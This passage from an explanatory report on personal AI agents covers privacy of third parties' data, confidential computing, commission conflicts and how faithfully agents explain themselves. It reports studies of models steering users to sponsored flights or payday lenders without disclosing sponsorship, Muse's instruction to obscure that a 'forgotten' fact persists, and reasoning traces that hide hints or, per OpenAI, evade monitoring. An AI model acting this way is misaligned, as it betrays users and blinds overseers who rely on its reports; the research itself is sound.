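On that account, the sister's email should not be used to train a model. It is less clear what happens if the user later asks how to support her sister and Muse answers from its own note about the divorce, because that chat would contain what the email revealed but not the email itself. Keeping data out of training also doesn't limit how long Meta stores it.

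OpenAI's terms for its earlier ChatGPT agent were similar. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* found that training was on by default for ordinary customers and off for business and education accounts. If the user had enabled memory, ChatGPT could also save some of what it found in her connected accounts. OpenAI said it did not collect text, such as a password, that she typed into the agent's browser after taking control of it. Dots are a later product with wider access, so these terms are only a rough guide to what OpenAI may do with a dot's data. OpenClaw users choose their own model, and the model provider's terms apply to everything OpenClaw sends to it.

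### Keeping the email at home

If the model runs on the user's own device, no provider has to receive the email. The difficulty is memory. A model with N parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in b bits, needs about

$$\frac{N \times b}{8}$$

bytes for the parameters alone. At 4 bits each, 40 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes before the model has read a word. Muse Glimmer, Meta's model for personal devices, needs roughly 24 to 32 gigabytes of available memory, which was more than the columnist's laptop could manage in The Irish Times' *Will the world trust Zuckerberg on personalised AI* (2026). A smaller model may also be easier to deceive, as the web experiments by Khodayari and colleagues suggested.

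Self-hosting often provides less privacy than people expect. OpenClaw keeps its files and memory on the user's machine, but most people connect it to a company's model, and that company receives the context at every step. Even with a local model, the mail service still holds the sister's email, and the operator of any website the assistant visits can see what it looked for. The user also has to do the security work that a provider would otherwise do.

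### An attested request, step by step

Confidential computing is a way to use a large model in the cloud without letting the cloud's owner read the request. The data stay encrypted except inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that the server's administrators can switch off but should not be able to inspect. To tell such a server from an ordinary one, the user's phone needs attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software a remote computer is running.

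Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones, and Google followed with Private AI Compute in November 2025. A request to Apple's system works roughly like this:

1. The phone contacts Apple through a relay that another company runs, so Apple's servers don't learn the phone's internet address.
2. A server's security chip signs a statement about the server:

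$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k\big(H(\text{software}),\, pk\big)$$

Here H(software) is a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, pk is a public key that lets others encrypt messages to this server, and k is a signing key that stays inside the chip.

3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of Apple's software releases. If the fingerprint isn't there, the phone sends nothing.
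4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. The machines that pass it along can't.
5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the data.

Google's system runs its models on the company's own AI chips, called TPUs. The phone checks a front-end server, which checks the machines behind it before passing on the request.

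The user still has to trust quite a lot. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless, so someone independent has to study what the company publishes. Barczentewicz's *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, which analyzes a private chat mode that Meta built on the same principles, calls that kind of transparency "still partial". Apple also designs the server's chip, the phone that checks the server, and the software on both, so a dishonest Apple could defeat the scheme, although it would risk discovery.

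The hardware protections can fail too. In October 2025, academic researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and could forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company that owns the data centre has but most criminals don't. The result doesn't directly apply to Apple, because it uses its own chips.

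Hiding conversations from staff also makes misuse and malfunctions harder to investigate. Barczentewicz considers the privacy worth this loss of human review. But privacy may not require giving up so much oversight. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali of OpenAI argues that attestation and encryption can support strong safeguards. For example, a provider could run its misuse classifier inside the protected environment and release only the classifier's verdict.

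### Why memory makes confidential computing harder

Apple's and Google's systems can discard each request, but an assistant has to remember the sister's lift until Tuesday. It therefore needs an encrypted disk and somewhere to keep the key. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (All Systems Go!, 2026), a conference talk, proposes a separate key service. When the virtual machine first starts, it encrypts its disk with a random key and stores the key with the service. At every later start, the service releases the key only after verifying the machine's identity. Anthropic, describing a similar design, notes that the decision about which machines to trust then "ultimately rests on the keyserver". If the provider runs that server, the user still has to trust the provider, which is one reason Anthropic is exploring key servers managed by other parties.

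Meta has promised a Muse Confidential VM, encrypted with a key that only the user holds. It launched Muse without the VM in September 2026, saying it would follow "later this year", and it was still unavailable on 6 October. The design is difficult partly because Muse works while its user is asleep, so the machine must be able to use her key without her. Muse also writes its own tools and edits itself, and an attestation is of little use if the software keeps changing. All Systems Go!'s *Running mutable OS images on Confidential VMs* (2026), another talk at the same conference, warns that moving ordinary, changeable systems onto confidential machines often resembles "security theater". Meta could attest only the fixed safety services and let the rest change. It would also have to protect the servers that run the model, or the sister's email would be readable once it reached them.

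None of this would stop an attacker who gets in through the assistant itself, as NebuSec did through Muse's browser.

### What Time found in Muse's instructions

Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (6 October 2026) gives the clearest public account of what a provider's system keeps. Time analysed Muse's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser. Every hour, Muse updates pages about its user and about people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages cover how the user met each person, what they have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in the user's social group. After the sister's email, the pages might well include the divorce.

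Muse also infers goals that the user has "not said out loud" and records which prompts she responds to. An example in its instructions describes a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 PM. Each night, Muse analyses the day's conversations.

Some of what the agent learns goes to Meta. The instructions describe agents on many virtual machines sharing lessons with one another after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told Time that it uses these lessons to improve the product and doesn't pass them directly between machines. That is consistent with its promise that no other agent can reach a user's data, but conclusions drawn from that data still leave the user's machine. Even without names, a lesson about an unusual family situation could identify the family to someone who knows them. Meta's reply doesn't make clear whether turning off training also turns off the lessons.

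A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings and said Muse remembers what matters to its user, "including information about others that you choose to share". The instructions show what Meta designed Muse to do, but some dossiers may be thinner or less accurate than Meta intended.

### People who never used the assistant

The sister has no Muse account and may never learn that the page about her exists. Such pages could soon cover a large part of the population. If a share q of people use an assistant and someone corresponds with n people, the chance that at least one of them uses it is

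$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

if they choose independently. Muse's 4 million users in early October were about 1.5% of American adults. Someone who corresponded with 50 adults would therefore have had a roughly even chance, about 53%, of writing to at least one Muse user. The true figure depends on how users cluster and how many of them connect their mail.

In Meta's defence, people have always kept details about others in address books and diaries without asking permission, and an assistant that ignored everyone but its user couldn't arrange a family dinner. But a user's sister can ask her to keep a secret, and a diary isn't reorganised every hour on a company's servers. "Choose to share" also overstates how much a user chooses when she connects an inbox, because that one decision covers thousands of emails, most of which other people wrote. She can agree to the risks to herself, but she has no authority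 to accept them for her sister.

The sister can't easily refuse for herself. Krištopaitytė (2026) writes in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that "there's no way to opt out." Meta does have a form for objecting to AI training, which covers a person's public information and her own interactions with Meta's AI. But Meta warns on the form that someone else in a chat can share her messages with the AI, and that the company may process information about people who object or don't use its products.

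European data protection law exempts individuals who handle other people's data for purely personal purposes, but not the companies that provide the tools they use. In the EU, Meta therefore needs a legal basis for holding the sister's data that doesn't depend on the user's consent.

### Inspecting, correcting and erasing memory

Muse's users can read and export the files it writes about them. This is more reliable than asking the assistant "What do you remember about me?", as OpenAI suggested for ChatGPT, because a model can leave things out of its answer. But Time doubts that most Muse users know the files exist.

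Erasing a fact is harder because it exists in several places. When a user tells Muse to forget something, the message where she mentioned it may stay in the chat. Muse is instructed not to point this out or "frame that as something Muse failed to erase", so a user could reasonably conclude that the information was gone. Corrections may not last either, because the software may later reread the original email and write the same note again. Keeping a list of things not to relearn could prevent this, but the list would itself record them.

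Lessons that Meta has already collected no longer carry the user's name, so Meta would struggle to find and delete hers. Turning off training affects future models but doesn't remove anything from a model that has already learned from her conversations. The dependable way to remove what it learned is to retrain the model without her data, which is far too expensive to do for each request.

Encryption would protect the user from Meta but make it harder for her sister to get pages about herself erased. Meta would have to search its users' virtual machines to delete every such page, and it could not read them with Muse Confidential VM. Only the users could then find and remove the pages, and the sister would have to know which users to ask.

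## Whose interests the assistant serves

A loyal assistant acts in its user's interests even when its provider or a seller would gain if it did otherwise. Suppose a user asks her assistant to find a plumber, and it books a firm that charges £300 for a job that an equally good one would do for £240. The more expensive firm may have misled the assistant with invented reviews. The assistant may be weak and have stopped looking after the first acceptable offer. Or its provider may earn a commission from the firm. The user overpays by £60 in each case, but the assistant is disloyal only if the commission affected its choice.

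Loyalty is also different from obedience. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $425 and $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed her instruction, and she may be pleased because she doesn't know about the lower price. A human agent who did this would have broken a legal duty. In Gabriel and Keeling's account of alignment, this is a case where the provider gains at the user's expense.

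### How providers earn money

OpenAI charges for dots. A subscription brings in the same amount whichever plumber the assistant picks, so the provider has little reason to favour one. But the provider saves computing costs if the assistant compares two quotes instead of ten, and loses income if the user leaves. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that a developer with a commercial interest in engagement also controls the training, persona and memory that shape how the system responds. The developer could therefore make the user more dependent on the assistant than is good for them.

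Advertising conflicts more directly with impartial advice, because advertisers pay to influence what people choose. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning about $100 million a year at an annualised rate, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026).

Muse is free to use, but Mark Zuckerberg told investors on 21 October that Meta would charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). He expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*).

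The seriousness of the conflict depends on the terms. Suppose Meta charged 5%, an invented figure, and only the £300 plumber had signed up. Meta would earn £15 from a choice that costs the user an extra £60. If both plumbers paid 5%, Meta would earn £15 from one and £12 from the other, so it would gain only £3 by steering her to the more expensive one. But it would earn nothing if Muse told her that the repair was still under guarantee and she didn't need to hire anyone. A uniform fee reduces the incentive to favour one seller, but the provider still gains from every sale.

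OpenAI may eventually face the same problem. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* quotes Sam Altman as saying to expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday, and many of them are unlikely to pay a monthly fee.

### What models do when their company has sponsors

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and encouraged but did not order them to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model could offer a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a bias towards particular airlines couldn't explain the results. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1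 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to users who seemed poor. The models in that test had to infer the user's wealth from details in the request, but a personal assistant may have the user's bank statements.

Wu and colleagues then varied the user's wealth w and the commission rate r, which was 1%, 10% or 20%. They modelled the probability P of a sponsored recommendation as

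$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s$$

where c<sub>s</sub> is the price of the sponsored flight and c<sub>n</sub> the price of the other one. β measures how strongly the model's choice responds to the user's extra cost, γ how strongly it responds to the company's commission, and α how far it leans towards the sponsor whatever the numbers are. Most models responded to the user's cost, but their response to the commission was less consistent. The company's suggestion seems to have mattered more than the amount it stood to earn, so a cap on commission rates might not prevent this kind of steering. Some models, however, already favoured the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly have increased the rate.

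In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when the models mentioned the alternative, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 98% of cases. Instructing models to serve only the customer usually helped, but it often backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

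Maier and colleagues repeated the work with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, but in only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Asking for a table is an easy remedy for a user who chooses her own flight. It helps less if the assistant buys while she is asleep, and she can't learn from the table about a flight that the assistant left out. Maier and colleagues found no comparable remedy for the most harmful case, in which payday lenders were the sponsors and the user was in financial distress. The open models promoted a lender in 95.8% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials.

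These models were following the company's wishes. Maier and colleagues connect the result to the instruction hierarchy, which helps an assistant ignore a stranger's email but also ranks the provider, and therefore its sponsors, above the user. The main responsibility thus lies with whoever writes the instructions. Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions for their experiment, so the results show what could happen if a provider wrote similar ones. They are not evidence that Meta or OpenAI does.

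### Whether people notice

Steering users is profitable only if they go along with it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

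| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

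The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. With the labels and warning, the rate of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but it was still much more persuasive than the search engine.

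Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the others. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those who had faced persuasion kept it about as often as everyone else. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by only about 5 percentage points. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect people's choices, but not how much they would lose if the sponsored products were worse.

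### Biases that nobody paid for

Models also make poor choices when no commission is involved. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop with eight products in two rows and had models buy one. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to find out what caused each choice. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

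A "Sponsored" label made all three models a little less likely to choose a product. It would cut a 10% chance of selection to between 7.9% and 8.9%. This is consistent with the flight experiments, because there the assistant's own company encouraged it to favour sponsors. The shop's "Overall Pick" badge would raise the same 10% chance to between 19.9% and 42.6%. Sellers could also exploit the models' preferences. When Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite a product's description without inventing any features, the product's sales rose significantly in a quarter of the tests, once by 23.6 percentage points.

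*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, simulates a market with AI agents on both sides. Up to 100 customers' assistants search among 300 restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay. A customer's benefit from a purchase is

$$U = V F - P$$

where V is what it is worth to her to get everything she asked for, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything and 0 if anything is missing. If a meal is worth $20 to her and costs $9, she gains $11. If one dish is missing, she loses $9.

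The assistants accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a slow one. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Some models also sent more money to businesses with fake awards or reviews, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly did. Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to the agents' mistakes rather than to misaligned incentives.

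Newer models should make fewer of these mistakes, since Allouah and colleagues found that basic errors declined with each release. But a bias can turn into disloyalty if a provider discovers it and sells the advantage it creates. If Meta knew that Muse usually took the first offer, it could charge plumbers to reply first, and it would then have a financial reason not to fix the bias.

### Bargaining between unequal assistants

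A loyal assistant can still get its user a bad deal if the other side has a better negotiator. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, including electronics and cars. Both sides saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and the two sides had up to 30 rounds to agree.

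The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator, was the seller, changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, but when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points. On a £1,000 washing machine, those maximum differences would be £26 and £149. A user who pays for a better assistant may therefore gain less than a shop that pays for one.

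The models acting for buyers sometimes exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price. They also settled sooner when their budgets were large, even though their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. These are failures of competence, since no one had given the models a reason to favour the seller. They suggest that users should be careful about telling their assistants the most they would pay.

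### A legal duty of loyalty

A client often can't judge a lawyer's or doctor's work, so the law treats such professionals as fiduciaries, who must put the client's interests before their own. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, propose that US law impose a similar duty on companies that develop or deploy AI agents, starting with healthcare and finance. They argue that existing law is unlikely to impose this duty on its own, because it treats software as a tool, and a user doesn't control the company behind it as closely as agency law requires.

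Their proposal would require companies to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent. Companies could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use data for anything beyond the user's task, a standard that Muse's opt-out for training might not meet. They would also need explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would similarly prohibit agents from benefiting their providers to the user's detriment.

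Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough, and the weak effect of labels in the e-book experiment supports them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* goes further and treats the conflict itself as a breach of loyalty, even if it causes no harm. Correcting the system's answers doesn't remove the conflict, because the developer still has the same interest when it makes its next decision. By that reasoning, Meta's fee would be a problem even if Muse always found the best plumber. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out most ways of funding a free assistant. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) is more permissive, since it would let a company disclose a conflict, eliminate it or refuse the service.

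One objection is that a duty to serve the user's interests can't be enforced if nobody can define those interests. The user might prefer the £300 plumber because he comes out on Sundays. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* says that a fiduciary assistant should sometimes refuse a request for the user's own good, such as one for self-harm advice. If that reasoning extended to shopping, a provider could defend a profitable recommendation as good for her. A narrower duty would avoid much of this difficulty by requiring only that the provider's gain play no part in the choice. A court could then find a breach without deciding which plumber was best for her.

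Businesses could still promote themselves. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends that general-purpose assistants stay neutral and that merchants use separate, openly commercial agents. The plumber could then have his own sales agent, and the user would know that it worked for him.

### Comparing choices with and without a commission

Disloyalty is hard to prove because a user who asks for a plumber sees only the one the assistant chose. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that her loss is usually too small to be worth a lawsuit. Companies' own tests may also miss the problem. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes an audit for travel assistants, notes that companies commonly measure whether a customer booked. A message that steers her to a worse hotel with a higher commission can score as well on that measure as one that finds her a better hotel.

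*Loyal Agents*, a project of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, is building sandboxed tests of loyalty, judged by a language model. Greenwood's *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* gives the example of a user who needs a dishwasher. A loyal agent would compare machines by the user's needs and budget. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* adds that the agent should resist hidden kickbacks. Consumer Reports has an interest here because it is investing in research on such agents.

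The most direct test is to give an assistant the same request, memory and list of sellers many times, with the commission switched on in half the runs. The cost of steering to the user is then

$$\Delta = E[U \mid \text{no commission}] - E[U \mid \text{commission}]$$

where U is how well the choice serves her. An assistant that is merely weak or easily misled will choose badly in both conditions, so Δ isolates the effect of the commission. *CAVEAT* (2026) uses this kind of design to test how agents cope with manipulative shopping sites. It keeps the products, prices and best choice the same, and switches eight steering mechanisms on or off together. Those mechanisms belong to the shop, so *CAVEAT* tests whether an agent is easily misled, but an auditor could apply the same method to a provider's commission.

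Small effects require many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ in how often the assistant picks a seller, an auditor needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

runs in each condition, where p is the usual rate. If the assistant normally picks the dearer plumber half the time and a commission raises that to 52%, the auditor needs about 10,000 runs with the commission and 10,000 without. That is feasible for a regulator but not for a user. The auditor would also need the provider's cooperation, because outsiders can't switch off its commission. And if the provider had trained the model to favour its partners, the model would favour them in both conditions and the comparison would miss it.

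A commission could also affect the questions an assistant asks. If the sponsored plumber is fast but expensive, the assistant might ask how soon the user needs him and never ask about her budget. It could then rank the plumbers honestly by her answer, and an auditor who checked only the final ranking would miss the commission's influence. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with two models. One asked a simulated user a question, and the other, which didn't know who the sponsor was, made the recommendation. A mild commercial instruction changed none of the 40 selections. That is reassuring, but 40 cases can't rule out an effect in a few per cent of purchases.

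### Assistants independent of platforms

One alternative to policing the conflict is an assistant whose provider has nothing to sell. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue for "agent advocates", which act for the user rather than a platform. They expect advocates to avoid the surveillance that platform agents would bring and even defend users against it. An advocate could also make it easier to leave a platform, coordinate with other users, and decide whether an article is worth its price.

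OpenClaw comes close to this, since no company has to earn a commission on what its users buy. But the model still has whatever biases its developer gave it. *Loyal Agents* is also developing a protocol to connect AI apps to separate memory managers, which could let a user change assistants without starting again.

Making an assistant independent removes the provider's conflict of interest but doesn't make the assistant harder to deceive. A shop can still try to steer it by putting favoured products in the top row. Independent assistants also need funding, and if that comes from subscriptions, people who can't afford one will be left with assistants that sellers pay for.

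### When loyalty harms other people

An assistant that served only its user's interests could falsely tell a plumber that a rival had quoted £200. Human fiduciaries owe loyalty within limits. A lawyer, for example, must be loyal to a client but may not lie to a court. A duty of loyalty can similarly settle conflicts between the user and the assistant's provider without permitting the assistant to cheat other people.

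Honest bargaining can also have unfair results. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, whatever one side gained, the other lost. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with more resources could use their agents to dominate people with fewer. It calls it an open question whether this would be worse than existing inequality, and says agents could greatly reduce platforms' power over their users. It discusses remedies such as a basic level of service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. But if agents dealt only with their equals, a plumber with a basic assistant might lose customers who had better ones.

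## Explaining what the assistant did and why

A user who suspects her assistant chose a plumber because of a commission can ask it why. It will probably give a sensible answer, but that answer may have nothing to do with how it made the choice.

Researchers were studying what people want a personal assistant to explain long before language models. CALO, DARPA's office assistant, learned from its users and adapted its behaviour over time. In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) questioned people who had tested CALO and identified eight themes that affected their trust. Users wanted to see how CALO had reached a result and which sources it had used, and they wanted to check its work before letting it act alone. Glass and colleagues concluded that explanations could address most of these concerns. But the study recorded what users felt was missing,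 so it doesn't show that explanations would have helped them notice CALO's mistakes.

CALO was also easier to explain than today's assistants. It stored its goals and the steps towards them as explicit data, so another program could look up which goal a task served and put the stored justification into ordinary language. A language model has no such record, so an explanation of its actions has to come from another source.

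### Four explanations of one payment

When the user asks why the assistant paid the plumber £480, the amount in an older estimate, instead of the £430 on his invoice, she could get four different responses.

One is the action log, a record of what the assistant did that the surrounding software makes, not the model. For this payment it might look like this:

```
09:02:11  search_mail   query="plumber invoice"    3 results
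09:02:14  read_mail     "Estimate", 3 May
09:02:15  read_mail     "Invoice", 28 May
09:02:31  send_money    payee=plumber  amount=480.00
09:02:33  bank reply    accepted
```

One kind of explanation is the summary the assistant sends when it has finished, such as "I've paid the plumber's invoice." Another is the reason it gives if the user then asks about the extra £50, for example that the difference is tax. A third is a causal account of what happened inside the model to make it write £480 instead of £430.

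| | Source | What it can tell her | What it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | The harness | How much went to whom and when, and which emails the assistant opened | Why it used one figure and not the other |
| Summary | The model | What the assistant presents as the result, in a form that is quick to read | Whether the result is real |
| Stated reason | The model | A possible justification, which she can check | Whether that reason played any part |
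| Causal account | Researchers or tools with access to the model | Which inputs and internal steps led to £480 | Whether £480 was the right sum |

An explanation is faithful if it states the factors that produced the action. The tax story is unfaithful, and would be even if the plumber did charge tax. "I copied the figure from the estimate" would be faithful. It describes a mistake, but she can see from it what to correct.

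The log is the most dependable of the four because the model can't alter it if the harness keeps it out of reach. But this log would look the same whether the model copied £480 from the estimate or added £50 for tax. An assistant that works around the clock will also produce more log lines than most people would read. Users can at least inspect a dot's cloud computer themselves, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Jenkins and colleagues warn that when several companies supply parts of an assistant, the user may see only the final output while another company holds the log of the step that went wrong.

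### Explanations the user can check

A plan shown in advance can prevent a mistake as well as explain it. For example, a user who reads "Pay £480 to the plumber from the joint account" can object before the assistant pays. The plan is faithful only if it controls what happens next. CaMeL's plans meet this condition because the interpreter runs exactly the steps in the program. A model that writes a plan in prose can do something else if nothing makes it follow the plan.

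An assistant can also link each statement to its source. If she clicks on "£480" in the summary and the estimate opens, she will see the problem immediately. But if the model chooses the link afterwards, it may well link to the invoice, because people normally cite an invoice to justify a payment. A link is more reliable when software has tracked where the figure came from, as CaMeL and FIDES do with labels. The labels can still be too broad. If the quarantined model reads both emails and returns one number, that number inherits both labels, and the user learns only that it came from one email or the other.

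People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, as Tim Miller found in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research in philosophy and psychology. If the user asks why the plumber is coming on Tuesday, she may mean "Why not Thursday?" or "Why not the plumber my sister uses?" Telling her that she has a school meeting on Thursday answers only one of those questions. An answer that compares the actual choice with an alternative is called contrastive. One way to find such an answer is to look for the smallest change that would have led to the alternative:

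$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') = \text{Thursday}$$

Here x is the situation the assistant faced, x′ is an altered version of it, d measures how much the two differ, and f gives the assistant's choice. If deleting the school meeting is enough to make the assistant move the visit to Thursday, the meeting explains the original choice.

The harness can test this without relying on what the model says about itself. It makes a copy of the calendar without the meeting, disconnects the real tools, and runs the planning step again. It could check the tax story in the same way, by removing the estimate. Because a model may respond differently to the same input, the harness should compare rates over many runs:

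$$\Delta = P(\text{pays } 480 \mid \text{all emails}) - P(\text{pays } 480 \mid \text{all emails but the estimate})$$

If the assistant pays £480 in 18 of 20 runs with the estimate and 1 of 20 without it, Δ is 0.85, and the estimate is almost certainly the cause. An audit that switches a commission on and off uses the same reasoning. Explaining one payment this way takes 40 extra runs, so a provider would probably reserve it for disputes. The method can also miss a cause. If the plumber had also mentioned £480 in a text message, removing either message alone might change nothing, so neither would seem to have mattered.

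### What reasoning traces leave out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer or act. The model uses the trace, since everything it writes becomes part of the context for what it writes next. But the trace can be an incomplete causal account, because other things in the context can influence the answer without appearing in the trace.

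*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for reasoning traces that contradicted each other. If a model answers yes both to "Is X larger than Y?" and to "Is Y larger than X?", its reasoning is probably a justification added afterwards for an answer that had some other cause. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning enabled showed it on 0.04%.

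The same Claude model did much worse on a test by Anthropic. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A and text saying that someone had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether this influence appeared in the trace.

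Some switches happen by chance, so they corrected for that. Let p be how often the hint moves the model from another answer to the hinted one, and q how often it moves the model to a different answer that nobody hinted at. With n options, the share of switches that the hint really caused is about

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

If there are four options, with p = 20% and q = 4%, then α is 0.9. If traces mentioned the hint in 27% of switches, the model's faithfulness score would be 0.27/0.9, or 30%.

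Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek R1 39%. For hints that involved misconduct, such as the unauthorised access, the scores fell to 20% and 29%. Claude's unfaithful traces averaged about 2,060 tokens, compared with 1,440 for its faithful ones, so they didn't omit the hint simply because they were too short. Some contained elaborate arguments for a wrong answer. Both models were also less faithful on harder questions.

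Chen and colleagues then trained a model by rewarding correct answers on hard problems. This made its traces more faithful at first, but its faithfulness scores levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they trained models in six environments where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

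Tests that use hints are severe because a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gave models clues too complicated to use without working them out, and reported in 2025 that the reasoning traces nearly always showed this work. Traces are therefore probably more trustworthy when the assistant compares five people's calendars than when it copies a number from an email or picks the plumber at the top of a list. This is a problem for users because a commission could influence a simple choice such as which plumber to hire.

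Work from 2026 adds the complication that users often don't see the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies how the reasoning of open-weight models diverges from their final answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that internal traces may be more faithful than the visible output. It also cites evidence from a study that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than models that don't reason first, though the study used only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Someone who reads only the assistant's final message may therefore get the less faithful account.

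GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, seems to behave better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but to be harder to check by reading its reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's traces are less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information, and that Astra has more control over what it writes in them. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such tests and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. It concludes that it needs ways of auditing models that don't depend on the traces.

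### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable approximation made of "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how features influenced one another and the answer. They then suppressed or boosted features in the original model to check whether its output changed as they expected from the graph.

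Researchers asked a model to add 36 and 59. The model estimated the total and, in parallel, worked out that the last digit must be 5, then combined the two results to get 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

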